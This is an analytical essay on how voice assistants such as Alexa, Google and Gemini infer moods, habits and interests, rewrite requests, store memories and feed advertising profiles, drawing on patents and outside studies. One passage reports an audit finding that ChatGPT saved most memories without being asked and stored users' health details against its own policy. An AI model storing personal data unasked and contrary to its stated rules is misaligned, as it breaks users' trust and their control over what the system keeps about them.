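A "sad" label is less trustworthy than the test results suggest, because most requests to a voice assistant presumably come from people who aren't sad. Suppose 5% of requests come from someone who sounds sad, and the classifier labels 70% of these "sad" (its sensitivity) and correctly avoids the label for 90% of the rest (its specificity). Out of 1,000 requests, 50 come from someone who sounds sad, and 35 of those get the label. The other 950 produce 95 false labels. Only 35 of the 130 "sad" labels, or 27%, are right.

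The assumption of 70% is generous. Gemini detected 70% of the sad clips in Debaupte and colleagues' test, but the six systems together detected only 38% and wrongly labelled about 11% of the other clips "sad". At those rates, if 5% of requests were sad, only about 16% of "sad" labels would be right. In the test, 37% of them were right (92 of 247), because sad clips were more common there than sad speech probably is in a kitchen.

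Repeated labels are less reliable than they would be if the mistakes were independent, because the same voice tends to cause the same mistake. With independent mistakes and the original figures, two "sad" labels in a row would be right about 72% of the time, provided the person's mood hadn't changed in between. But if Daniel naturally speaks slowly and quietly, the system could label him sad every day, and the wrong conclusion would look better supported the longer this went on.

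### Sounding sad and being sad

Even a perfect label would describe how Ruth sounds, which may not be how she feels. People hide sadness from their children, sound irritated when they are only in a hurry, and tell jokes in a flat voice. More training data wouldn't fix this, because the labels come from instructions to actors or from listeners' impressions, and neither shows what the speaker felt. Debaupte and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures only the emotion a speaker expresses, and they warn developers against claiming that a model can determine someone's inner state from the voice.

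One reply is that people often judge each other's moods by tone, with the same uncertainty, and mostly manage. Emotion does affect the voice, so tone provides some information, and an assistant may need only a rough idea of mood. Debaupte and colleagues suggest treating a mood label as one uncertain signal among others, once developers have tested it for their product. Systems are also slightly more accurate with broader categories, averaging 49% when they only had to distinguish positive, negative and neutral speech.

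This is a reasonable defence of an assistant that reacts to tone in the moment, but a weaker defence of one that stores the mood label. If Alexa gives Ruth a shorter answer because she sounds annoyed, it hardly matters if she isn't, because the effect of the mistake is over in seconds. A stored history in which Ruth was "sad" on 14 evenings in March is a set of conclusions about her feelings, and later decisions might rely on it. A friend who misjudged her tone could ask what was wrong, and she could correct them.

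### What companies have patented

Several companies have sought patents on using moods and other personal traits. Amazon obtained a US patent in October 2018 on inferring users' "physical and emotional characteristics", including illness, from their voices. Ma and Chen (2024), in *From Speech to Data*, describe the patent's purpose as targeted advertising. Spotify obtained a patent in 2021 on recommending music from cues that include the speaker's emotional state, but said that year that it had not used the invention in any product.

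Sarikaya's *Personalization of Experiences with Digital Assistants in Communal Settings* (2018), a patent application that Microsoft filed in 2016, describes an assistant for families or roommates who share a device. The system would group stored recordings by voice, work out how many people live there, and build a profile of each, so that nobody has to sign in. One version of the profile includes patterns for gender, age group, accent, height and emotional state. The system would also sort what each person says into topics such as travel, shopping and dining, and use past requests to make unprompted suggestions. Typed text and gestures could feed into the same analysis. In Ruth's kitchen, personalisation would be passive throughout, starting with enrolment.

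None of these patents and patent applications shows that a company does any of this, because companies patent many ideas they never build. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, and an application is a request for that right.

Amazon's description of Alexa+ is better evidence because it concerns a product on sale. Amazon says Alexa+ adapts "the sentiment, tone, and content of its responses", so that it can sound excited or empathetic when a customer's favourite team wins or loses. The system needs to know the team and the result to do that, but not the customer's tone of voice. An assistant could also respond to someone's tone and then discard its guess, so Amazon's statement doesn't show that Alexa+ stores moods.

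### Whether Google profiles the voice itself

Ma and Chen tested whether Google uses the sound of people's voices, as well as their words, to profile them. They had a program browse the web as an invented person until Google had built a profile of that person. They tracked eight categories of the profile, including gender, income, education and parenthood, in My Ad Center, where Google shows users some of its inferences. Then they stopped the browsing and played computer-generated voice commands to a Google Nest Mini speaker. The commands were meant to be neutral, such as setting and cancelling a timer. If Google had labelled the profile female, the voice was male, and vice versa.

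In the profile they present in detail, two of the eight categories changed after about 50 neutral commands. Household income went from "moderately high" to "high", and education went from a high school diploma to a bachelor's degree. Gender stayed female even though the voice was male. A single neutral command had no visible effect on a new account, and neither did about 50 on a profile that already included voice commands.

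Ma and Chen conclude that Google uses voice recordings for profiling, and report changes in up to five of the eight categories. That figure appears to come from a separate test with revealing commands, such as ones that hinted at a lower income. Relationship status, income and industry changed after about 50 of these commands, and education and employer size changed after another 100. The wording of the commands alone could explain those changes.

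The neutral test doesn't isolate the effect of the voice either. Google receives the words and time of a request along with the sound, and My Ad Center may also still have been updating in response to the earlier browsing. To rule out a delayed update, Ma and Chen would have needed a matching profile that received no commands. To show that the voice mattered, they would have needed to play identical commands in different voices to matching profiles.

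The paper's most suggestive result comes from a new account that received ten revealing commands. The commands portrayed a married man with a high income who worked in finance, but the voice was female, and Google labelled the account female. However, Google also labelled the account holder a married homeowner with no children who worked for a large employer. The other two profiles in the paper had these same labels before any voice commands, and both were female. Google may fill in common guesses when it knows little about an account, and "female" could be one of them.

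The study does not clearly contradict Google's statement that it personalises advertisements using the text of requests, not the audio. Ma and Chen used three speakers and a small number of profiles, and they advise caution in applying the results to smart speaker users in general.

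## How stored interactions change what the assistant does

The best-documented changes in an assistant's behaviour are based on what people say and do, not how they sound. An assistant can learn that one request usually means another, adapt to one person's speech, predict a household's habits, or recall a fact from an earlier conversation. Amazon's engineers have published details of several of these methods.

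### Learning from rephrased requests

When Alexa plays the wrong song, people often interrupt it and ask again in different words. Amazon uses these second attempts to correct the first ones. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which had already been running for nine months. The system took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between one request and the next. It reduced each request to its meaning, so that "play" and "put on" the same album counted as the same request.

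A session counted as a failure if, for example, the customer ended it by saying "stop" or gave up after Alexa couldn't find what they wanted. Every other session counted as a success, including those where the customer let the wrong song play because correcting Alexa was too much trouble.

The engineers treated these sessions as an absorbing Markov chain. In this kind of model, each state has a fixed probability of leading to each other state, until the process reaches an end state that it cannot leave. The requests are the ordinary states here, and success and failure are the end states. To find a replacement for a request s, the system gives each candidate t a score:

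score(t) = N(s, t) × P(success | t)

N(s, t) is the average number of times that a session starting with s reaches t. P(success | t) is the probability that t leads straight to success. If Q is the table of probabilities of moving from one request to another, the system finds N by adding up routes of every length:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + ... = (I − Q)⁻¹

The term I stands for the starting request, and each further power of Q covers routes one step longer. The score is therefore the share of sessions starting with s that end successfully at t. The system chooses the request with the largest share and changes nothing if that request is s.

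Suppose 100 people say "play Hello" and Alexa plays the Lionel Richie song. Of these, 40 let it play, 10 give up, and 50 ask again with "play Hello by Adele", which succeeds 90% of the time. The original request scores 0.40 and the rephrased one scores 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, so the system starts treating "play Hello" as "play Hello by Adele". It doesn't tell users about the change, because the engineers thought asking for confirmation each time would annoy them.

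If people's tastes stay the same, 45 in 100 now get the right song at the first attempt, up from 40. The net gain is small, but 45 people are better off and up to 40 are worse off. Those who want Lionel Richie can still ask for him by name, so they lose only a few seconds. But the system chose one request as the answer for everyone, although it accounted for less than half of the sessions.

In a live trial lasting over two weeks, the real system cut the rate of failed interactions by more than 30% by rewriting requests. Rewrites that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly hurt by 11.8 to 1, so about one in 13 of the rewrites with a clear effect made things worse. This ratio counts rewrites rather than people. With enough customers, the change to "play Hello" would count as a single success, even if it made results worse for Lionel Richie fans.

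Many of the corrections are hard to object to, such as changing "play maj and dragons" to "play imagine dragons", but others were wrong. For example, the system changed a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" to "Carter Four", perhaps because the newer album had been unavailable for a while and people had settled for the older one. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* gives a similar explanation: if customers can't get a song and often fall back on the same hit, the system may learn that the hit is what they wanted. Amazon keeps a list of substitutions that the system must not make.

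Ruth's past requests help train the system, but the system does not consult them when she asks for "Hello", so this is not passive personalisation in the strict sense.

### When corrections distort the data

The rewrites also affected the data the system learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alexa often mishears a request for the Lorde song "Team" as "play theme", and the system learns to correct it. Customers then stop rephrasing, so "play theme" begins to look like a successful request and the system drops the correction. Customers start rephrasing again, and the cycle repeats.

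Including every rewrite in the session record to fix this causes the opposite mistake. If the system wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the customer's complaint makes the original request look faulty, although it worked before the system rewrote it.

The 2022 version instead compares results for people whose request the system rewrote with results for people whose request it left alone, then estimates the probability that rewriting is better. It personalises this estimate by using the individual customer's record if that is large enough, and otherwise uses the records of all customers. In a live trial of nearly six weeks, covering six languages, it reduced failures by 23% (German) to 31% (French) compared with the earlier model.

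The system still tends to follow the larger group of users when a request is rare or people mean different things by it. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem in practice because more personalised parts of Alexa can handle such requests. Those parts only help customers for whom they have enough data. They also warn that if a popular rewrite suddenly stops working, the system may need about as much negative feedback as it had positive feedback before it stops using that rewrite. Amazon relies on separate, faster checks to limit the damage.

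### Corrections from one customer's history

Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents*, tested a way of rewriting misheard requests using each customer's past requests. For example, a customer says "laundry room on" and Alexa transcribes this as "launch room on". The system proposes "laundry room on" because the customer often turns on the laundry room and has never successfully used the name "launch room". Alexa's language software then processes both versions, and another program chooses between them.

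The customer's "memory" consisted of four weeks of successful smart-home commands. A command counted as successful if Alexa carried it out and the customer didn't follow it with another related command within a set time. The researchers collected failed commands from the following week and what people said next, then tested whether the system could predict the second attempt from the first. The system also received the speech recogniser's five best guesses at the words.

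The model rewrote requests much better when it could use the customer's history. The researchers scored it on both how many of its rewrites were right and how many fixable requests it caught, with 1 as a perfect score. Their main model scored 0.225 without the history and 0.856 with it. When they set the better model so that 90% of its rewrites were right, it caught about 42% of the fixable requests. The test used past data and counted a rewrite as wrong if the customer had changed their mind, for example from the television to a lamp.

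A system that learns from habit can fail when someone makes an unusual request. If Ruth's history contains "turn on bedroom" but never "turn off bedroom", a system that can only pick from past requests may turn the light on when she asks to turn it off. The better model could combine "turn off" from the new request with "bedroom" from her history. According to *PENTATRON* (2022), another study of query rewriting, a system limited to past requests is more stable and easier to control.

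Researchers are still working out when to leave a request unchanged. *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting* (2026), on video search, warns that rewriting every query adds noise. Its method looks for searches that people abandoned within 2.4 seconds, and accepts the next search as a personal correction only if the added words appear in the user's history. *WeFair* (2026), also on video search, trains its system with a separate set of queries that should stay unchanged. Wrong rewrites probably matter more on a speaker, because Alexa usually plays one song, while a page of search results may still contain the right video.

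### Adapting speech recognition to one speaker

An assistant can also become better at recognising one person's speech. A speech recogniser normally starts with a model trained on many speakers. Engineers can adapt it by training it further on recordings of one person, paired with the correct words, until it makes fewer mistakes with that voice. A lighter method leaves the model unchanged and gives it a list of likely words, such as the names in the person's contacts.

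If a voice assistant adapts its speech recognition to a user on the device, the recordings can stay there, but the device needs enough computing power and the improvement may not carry over to other devices. If the adaptation happens in the cloud, the same model can serve every device in the house, but the company receives the recordings. Either way, the user should notice fewer misunderstandings. But if the system treats its own wrong transcripts as correct, it can learn to repeat its mistakes. It may also do worse for one person if it mistakes them for someone else in the house and uses the model adapted to that other person.

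People whose speech differs most from the training data have the most to gain. Shor, Emanuel and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing ASR for Dysarthric and Accented Speech with Limited Data*, adapted a recogniser to individual people with ALS, which can slur speech, and to people with strong accents. Word errors fell by 62% for people with ALS and by 35% for accented speakers. The adapted recogniser still got about one word in ten wrong for people with mild speech difficulties and one in five for those with more serious ones. The tests used prepared phrases, so spontaneous requests in a noisy kitchen might be harder to recognise.

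An improvement of this size could decide whether someone who can't easily use a light switch or a keyboard can use a voice assistant. This is the strongest case for adapting an assistant to a person. But 71% of the improvement came from only five minutes of speech, so it doesn't necessarily justify keeping years of recordings. The adaptation also doesn't have to be passive, because a person can record those five minutes on purpose.

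It is unclear whether Alexa adapts its speech recognition to each customer in this way. Amazon says it trains its models on interactions from a diverse range of customers so that the models can handle different accents and speech patterns, but this improves the models that all customers share. Amazon also uses the recordings behind a voice ID to improve Alexa's "voice recognition capabilities", which may only mean recognising who is speaking.

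### Predicting habits

Alexa's Hunches feature predicts how a household wants its lights, locks and other devices set. When Amazon launched it in 2018, it only made suggestions, such as reminding people that they had left a light on or a door unlocked. At the end of 2020, Amazon added the option of letting Alexa act on its hunches (Grossman, 2020, *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask*). Alexa could then turn off lights or adjust the heating when it inferred that everyone was out or asleep.

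Grossman writes that Alexa learns from when customers talk to it and when they use their connected devices. According to Amazon Science's *The science behind Hunches*, a neural network combines each device's past use, name, type and group into a vector, which it uses to predict whether the device will be on or off at a given time.

But a light that is normally off at midnight may be on for a good reason, so a second model predicts whether the customer would accept the suggestion to turn it off. Before Alexa acts, other models estimate how bright it is and whether people have left or gone to bed.

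Homes with only one smart bulb provide little data, so Amazon groups similar devices from different homes. In one example, it sorted a sample of 100,000 devices into 60 clusters, one of which consisted mainly of porch lights that stay on for hours. A device called "First Light" was grouped with the outdoor lights, apparently because its owner used it as one. The system can also infer, without being told, that "Plug 1" is in the living room if it goes on and off with the living-room lights.

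Grouping also produces mistakes. Amazon Science notes that a "bedroom light" may be in the main bedroom, a guest room or a closet, and that two homes with identical devices may use them differently. A habit can also belong to only one member of the household. Suppose Ruth turns off the kitchen light at ten every night, and one evening Colin stays up reading there. If he says nothing and no sensor detects him, Alexa may turn off the light as if everyone had gone to bed.

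Whether Alexa asks before acting on a hunch depends on the settings. Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off* states that Hunches is on by default, but this applies only to suggestions. Customers have to set up automatic actions themselves, according to Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*. That page lists one exception, automatic grouping, which adds devices to groups by default. Adding a device to a group matters less than turning off a light, but commands to the group would then also affect that device.

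Heather Zorn, an Amazon vice-president, told Amazon's news site that if someone who always turns off the kitchen light at ten forgets one night, Alexa can offer to turn it off and, if they agree, keep doing so in future. Unlike Colin, who hasn't agreed to anything, this customer has agreed to the practice, so the automatic actions are only partly passive, even though the customer doesn't ask for each one.

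Alexa's predictions can also conflict with other automation. A smart thermostat often has its own schedule, so Amazon gave manufacturers a way to decide which system is in control. On Honeywell Home thermostats, for instance, turning on the schedule turns off Hunches.

Amazon's published figures don't measure how well Hunches works. Amazon Science reported that Alexa started one in four smart-home interactions without anyone speaking, and by about 2022 Amazon put this at over 30%. Both figures include Routines, which are often sequences of actions that customers set up themselves. They also count how often Alexa acted, rather than how often people wanted it to. Amazon promotes Hunches as a way to save energy, but Grossman's announcement doesn't include how much it saves.

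Tests of other systems suggest that identifying when to act is harder than identifying what someone usually does. *PersonalAlign* (2026) tested AI models that operate a screen on a person's behalf, using records of the person's past behaviour. The false-alarm rate was 57% for Gemini 3 Pro, 62% for GPT-5.1 and 92% for Qwen-Max. The other figures suggest that this rate is the share of situations needing no action in which the model proposed one anyway. These were general-purpose models, and newer ones may do better. Amazon trains its models specifically for the home, so Hunches could have a much lower rate.

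Wrong predictions will matter more if Amazon extends prediction to shopping. Panos Panay, who runs its devices business, told Fortune (2025) that if someone orders groceries often enough, Alexa can ultimately "just order ahead of time for you". He was describing an aim, not an existing default. Colin can easily turn a light back on if Alexa turns off the wrong one, but an unwanted grocery order costs Ruth money and she has to return it.

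### Long-term memory

The restaurant list that Daniel got after Ruth's remark about Thai food relies on a different mechanism, long-term memory. Amazon tells customers what Alexa+ may remember, but its help pages don't explain how the memory works, so the description below covers the general design for assistants built on language models. The central part of that design is retrieving pieces of a user's history and adding them to the request, which *CoPersona* (2026) calls a dominant approach.

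First, a language model reads the conversation and extracts facts that might be useful later, such as "The user likes Thai food". The system stores each fact with a vector that represents its meaning. When Daniel asks for somewhere to eat, the system turns his question into a vector too and measures how similar it is to each stored vector, in much the same way as for voices. Suppose "The user likes Thai food" scores 0.7, "The user has a nine-year-old daughter" scores 0.5 and "The user's car is due for a service" scores 0.1. If the system uses the two highest-scoring facts, it adds them to the prompt, the text the language model works from. The model then answers as if Daniel had mentioned both facts himself.

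The stored sentence doesn't show that Ruth was speaking, that she was talking about noodles, or that this was six weeks ago, unless the designers add these details.

The system can also fail to find a relevant fact. In an example from BGR, a parent mentions on Tuesday that their daughter is allergic to peanuts, and on Friday asks Alexa+ to find a bakery for her birthday cake. Memory would be useful here, but because the second request doesn't mention allergies, the stored fact may score too low to be retrieved. The assistant would then recommend a bakery without considering the allergy. A parent who relies on the memory may not think to repeat the warning.

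According to *CoPersona*, when the history has none of the relevant information, the language model either gives a generic answer or makes up a personality that contradicts the real user. The study proposes borrowing information from other users who behave similarly. This might improve the answers, but some of the assistant's information about Ruth would then come from other people.

Designers can instead tell the model when not to personalise. *HiMeS* (2026), a memory system that uses past dialogue to rewrite new requests, instructs its model not to guess, and to leave a request unchanged if it is unrelated to earlier conversations or the model is unsure. This rule is sensible, but a language model may not always follow it or detect its own uncertainty.

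Amazon's statement that Alexa+ remembers details "when specifically asked" may conflict less with its Thai-food example than it seems to. The statement could mean that customers have to ask Alexa to store something, or that Alexa recalls an earlier conversation when they ask about it, which wouldn't rule out storing things unasked. The second reading better fits the Thai-food example and the rest of the same help page, where Amazon says that correcting the choice of "Hello" once is enough. Customers could easily take the first reading and assume that Alexa+ remembers only what they tell it to.

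Alexa+ also uses information from outside its conversations. Amazon wrote at launch that Alexa+ has a record of what customers have bought, listened to and watched. It may also use documents they have shared, so a meatball recipe could affect its answer to a question about Italian food. Amazon's shopping assistant uses the same information, and Amazon says that conversations and preferences "flow in both directions" between the two assistants. A remark in the kitchen could therefore change what Ruth sees when she shops, even apart from any advertising.

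Gemini for Home also uses saved details, such as a nanny's name, which it can link to camera footage. This personalisation is less passive than the Thai-food example if someone saved the name for that purpose.

### What an audit of ChatGPT's memory found

The most detailed evidence on which information such systems save comes from a chatbot. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of the users.

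ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without a detected request. The researchers detected requests by searching the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that". They may have missed requests worded differently, and perhaps some in other languages, since only 27 of the 80 users lived in the United States. But the share is so large that ChatGPT almost certainly created most entries without being asked.

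About 28% of entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 35% of participants had health information in their stored memories. A language model labelled the entries, and its labels matched human reviewers' labels only 74% of the time on these categories, so the exact figures are uncertain.

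The labels for psychological content were more reliable, with 93% agreement. Just over half of the entries described something about the user's mind, usually a preference or a goal. One recorded that the user feared failure, especially over career decisions, and another that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories are mostly faithful, and report that 84% are "directly grounded" in what users said. This figure is weaker than it sounds, because they measured the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier memories written by ChatGPT. When they compared the memories only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the figure was 63%.

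In a separate, more informative check, a language model rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that the model didn't have access to. One weakly supported memory was "User likes Nirvana", from a user who had asked for bands like Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

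If 9% of memories have little or no support, the 65 users have about three such memories each, on average. Most are probably harmless. The audit doesn't measure how often ChatGPT used these memories later, or whether they made its answers better or worse. It also leaves out memories that were accurate when ChatGPT stored them but have since gone out of date.

The results don't apply directly to Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, which may have different rules about what to keep. A kitchen speaker can also mishear words, pick up remarks meant for someone else, and attribute one person's preference to another, problems that a personal chatbot account mostly avoids. If Amazon's system saved memories as freely as ChatGPT did, its error rate would probably be higher.

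### Passing earlier conversations to skills

Information Alexa+ remembers can also affect other companies' services. When someone uses a skill, Amazon may send the developer relevant information from that person's earlier interactions. For example, a conversation about snorkelling gear can help a music skill build a holiday playlist. The customer doesn't have to repeat themselves, and the skill doesn't need access to the whole conversation.

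Customers may not know which company receives the information. If Ruth makes a request without naming a skill, Amazon may send the request to several skills and launch the one that seems most suitable. By default, Amazon asks for permission before sharing personal information such as her name or email address with developers. But in describing how Alexa+ shares "relevant" information from past interactions, Amazon doesn't mention asking for permission each time. It also doesn't define "relevant", so Ruth can't predict which of her remarks a skill will receive.

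A mistaken inference becomes harder to correct once Amazon has shared it with a skill's developer. Suppose Ruth had asked about snorkelling gear because Colin was going on holiday. The music skill might receive only a reference to a beach trip, with no indication that the trip was Colin's. Even if Ruth then deleted the conversation from her Alexa history, the developer could keep what it had received.

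## Advertising profiles built from voice commands

Requests to a voice assistant can also affect the advertisements people get, on the speaker and elsewhere. Amazon's example is a customer who asks Alexa for recipe ideas and then sees or hears advertisements for cooking utensils. Ruth asked for a noodle recipe in March. If a wok advertisement appears on a news site she reads the next day, her request may have caused it, but so may a search on her phone, and many people who have never mentioned noodles also see wok advertisements. Researchers outside the companies also have trouble telling what caused an advertisement, so they run tests with invented customers.

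### How outsiders measure a hidden profile

Advertising profiles are stored on a company's servers, so researchers test them with accounts whose whole history they control. They open a new account with no purchases or searches and give it a persona, an invented set of interests or circumstances, by playing scripted commands to a speaker. A second new account, the control, gets no commands. If the two accounts otherwise do the same things at the same time, any difference between them probably comes from the commands.

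Researchers can look for that difference in several places, including a company's reply to a data access request and advertising dashboards such as Google's My Ad Center. A data access request legally obliges the company to hand over the personal data it holds on the requester, but both sources depend on what the company decides to list.

Advertising auctions don't have this limitation. Many websites sell ad space through header bidding, in which advertisers' bids pass through the visitor's browser, so a researcher who controls the browser can record them. Advertisers tend to bid more for a visitor they know something about, so a high bid suggests that information about the persona has reached the bidder, though the researcher can't tell from the bid what the information was.

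### Alexa and the advertising auctions

The main study of Alexa used data access requests and ad auctions. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2023) created nine personas, each with its own Amazon account, Echo speaker, browser profile and internet address. They gave each persona one interest, such as fashion, dating or religion, and installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in that category. A computer-generated voice then spoke the sample phrases the skills' developers had listed. The control account had an Echo but no skills, and nobody spoke to it.

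The researchers logged each browser into its persona's Amazon account and sent all ten browsers to the same 200 websites at the same time. They did this six times after installing the skills and 25 times after using them. They discarded any changes the websites made to the browser profiles, so that one round of visits couldn't influence the next.

Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids, but using them did. The table shows the bids per thousand views after the personas had used their skills. It also lists the interests Amazon disclosed in response to data access requests made after that point.

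| Persona | Median bid | Mean bid | Significantly above control? | Interests Amazon disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets and animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | Yes | None |
| Religion and spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | Yes | None |
| Connected car | 0.099 | 0.267 | Yes | None |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | Yes | None |
| Navigation and trips | 0.099 | 0.255 | Yes | None |
| Fashion and style | 0.090 | 0.403 | Yes | Fashion, beauty, video entertainment |
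| Smart home | 0.071 | 0.218 | No | Electronics, DIY, home and kitchen, pet supplies |
| Wine and beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | No | None |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | No | DIY |
| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | – | None |

The median bids for all nine personas were about two to about five times as high as the control's. For six personas, the difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making nine comparisons.

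The study's headline figure is much larger, with bids up to 30 times higher. It comes from comparing the health and fitness persona's highest bid with the control's average bid. The highest bid is usually far above the average even within a single account, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of using Alexa. The persona's mean bid was only about twice the control's, and its bids overall were not significantly higher.

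The study used only one control account, which is a weakness. If the ten accounts had differed only by chance, the control would still have received the lowest bids one time in ten, making every persona look more valuable to advertisers. But the control's bids resembled the others before the personas started using their skills, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Amazon's replies to the data access requests are more direct evidence. The fashion persona had used Alexa only for fashion skills, and Amazon listed it as interested in fashion and beauty. Some of the other guesses were odd. Amazon added pet supplies to the smart home persona's interests between the two requests, and it listed the health and fitness persona as interested in electronics and DIY when that persona had only installed its skills.

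The advertisements themselves were harder to interpret. The researchers collected 20,210 and checked by hand the 334 that came from Amazon or from companies whose skills the personas had installed. Only the health and fitness persona saw advertisements for a dehumidifier, seven times. These may have been targeted, since one of that persona's skills reported on air quality. They could also be a coincidence, because only the religion persona saw advertisements for Amazon's Kindle (14 times) and its Eero wifi routers (12 times), and those products have little to do with religion.

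### How the information reached the bidders

Amazon probably contributed most to the higher bids. It interprets every request before a skill receives anything, and very few of the skills contacted other companies' servers directly. The navigation persona's skills contacted only Amazon, yet bids for that persona were significantly higher than for the control.

It is less clear whether Amazon passed anything on to other advertisers. Iqbal and colleagues found 41 companies that matched their browser identifiers with Amazon's, a practice called cookie syncing, which lets two companies recognise the same browser. These companies bid more than other advertisers for most of the personas. They might bid more for everyone, and the bids for the control account should show whether they do, but the published figures for that account contain an error. The median bid from the other advertisers is listed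 as 0.352 and the mean as 0.066. Bids can't be negative, so if half of them were 0.352 or more, the mean would have to be at least 0.176.

Before the study, Amazon stated in its policies that it collected people's interactions with Alexa, but Iqbal and colleagues found no mention of using them to target ads. Amazon added a disclosure of this use to its Alexa FAQs and privacy pages after the researchers released an early version of the paper. It also confirmed to reporters that customers may get interest-based ads with ad-supported music, radio and news, and said it does not share voice recordings with skill developers.

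That denial is compatible with the results. The study measured the effect of which skills a persona installed and used, and Amazon can record that without keeping any audio.

### Google's labels for unused accounts

*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri in 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months. The researchers took labels that Google uses to describe people, such as "married" or "homeowner", and wrote questions that someone with each label might ask. According to Northeastern University's *Your voice assistant is profiling you*, they recorded themselves asking the questions and repeatedly played the recordings to the assistants. They then checked whether the account had acquired the label.

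In their most surprising result, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Google labelled 195 of 200 new, unused accounts "homeowners". David Choffnes, one of the researchers, told Northeastern that new accounts also tended to be labelled as having a moderate or high income, a large employer and no children. Google had no behaviour to base these labels on, and the homeowner label would be wrong for renters who open accounts.

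These default labels make every experiment of this kind harder to interpret. If a persona asks about roof repairs and Google labels it a homeowner, the researchers learn almost nothing, because Google would almost certainly have applied that label anyway. The defaults also make it more likely that some of the labels Ma and Chen found after a few voice commands were default guesses.

A user who finds "homeowner" in My Ad Center can't tell whether Google inferred it from a question to the kitchen speaker or assigned it by default on the first day. A default label is arguably not a conclusion about anyone in particular, but someone who does own a home will probably assume that Google has been listening.

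### How often the labels were right

When the personas did ask questions, Google often failed to assign the expected label. It correctly labelled 70% of the accounts that asked a married person's questions, but only 10% of those meant to be in a relationship.

These percentages each come from ten accounts, so they are imprecise. Seven successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 93% for Google's true rate, and one success in ten gives an interval from nearly zero to 45%. The intervals overlap, but the gap between the labels is probably real. If Google were equally likely to succeed on both, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

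The study's average for voice also needs care. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report that 48% of the voice personas got the right label, compared with 63% of personas that typed their questions into a web search. The web average covers seven labels. The voice average covers only the five labels that Google got right at least once, and leaves out the two it never got right. Over the same seven labels, the voice average is 34%:

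(48% × 5 + 0% × 2) / 7 ≈ 34%

Including the failures roughly doubles the difference between voice and web searches, from 15 to 29 percentage points. The web tests had five accounts per label, so the averages correspond to about 24 of 70 accounts for voice and 22 of 35 for the web. If the accounts are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 9 to 48 points. Google therefore seems to learn less from spoken questions than from typed ones, though how much less is uncertain. Some of the gap might also come from speech recognition errors on the recordings.

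A low success rate is only partly reassuring. Choffnes suggested that Google's mistakes could benefit users by making it harder for advertisers to target them in ways they don't want. That holds for someone who would rather Google didn't know about their marriage, but a wrong guess about income could cause someone else to miss an advertisement for a job or a flat. The study didn't test whether this happens.

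### Delays before a label changes

Google's labels could take several days or weeks to change. A researcher who checks the dashboard the day after playing the commands may see no change and wrongly conclude that the assistant doesn't profile people. The delay also strengthens the suspicion that the web browsing in Ma and Chen's study, rather than the voice commands, caused some of the later changes.

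The delay makes it hard for ordinary users to test their own accounts. Suppose Daniel asks a Google speaker about nurseries on behalf of a friend, and three weeks later Google labels him the parent of a toddler. By then he has asked the speaker dozens of other things and may not remember the question that led to the label.

### Shopping requests to Alexa, and silence about Siri

Alexa was more consistent. Amazon assigned matching interests in every test where the persona made shopping requests and in none where it asked general questions. Choffnes said that people who ask Alexa about products will see those questions reflected on the web, for example in recommendations on Amazon's site.

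Amazon learns from more than shopping. In the earlier study, it inferred an interest in fashion from the use of skills, without any purchases. Amazon may have changed its system between the two studies, or it may treat the use of a fashion skill as closer to shopping than a question about the height of a mountain. Recipe requests also fall between shopping and general questions. Amazon gives the example of recipe requests leading to advertisements for cooking utensils, so Ruth's noodle request could count toward her advertising profile even though she bought nothing.

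Amazon files guests' requests under the household's account, so if Colin, a guest, asks Ruth's kitchen speaker for the price of walking boots, Ruth may see advertisements for boots on the websites she visits.

The researchers found no labels for Siri. When they asked Apple for the data on their test accounts, Apple replied that it had none. The simplest explanation is that Apple doesn't build advertising profiles from Siri requests, and nothing in the study contradicts this. But in 2020 Apple was storing Siri recordings under a random identifier, and if it still did so, a request for an account's data might return nothing even if records existed. Choffnes told Northeastern University that the team could neither confirm profiling by Apple nor rule it out.

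### Tests of the opt-outs

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested the tools that Google and Amazon offer for limiting profiling, but neither test establishes what happens to inferences from voice. For Google, they used accounts whose profiles came from web searches. The results apply to spoken questions only if Google treats the two sources alike, and the difference in accuracy between profiles built from each suggests that it may not.

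For Alexa, they judged the opt-out by the advertisements the account received, and didn't check whether Amazon still held interests for it. Amazon could stop showing Ruth advertisements for cookware but keep "cooking" among her interests, and use it for recommendations or if she switches personalised advertising back on. That may satisfy someone who only minds the advertisements, but someone who objects to the profile would need a second data access request after opting out to check whether the interests remain, and preferably a third some weeks later because of the delays.

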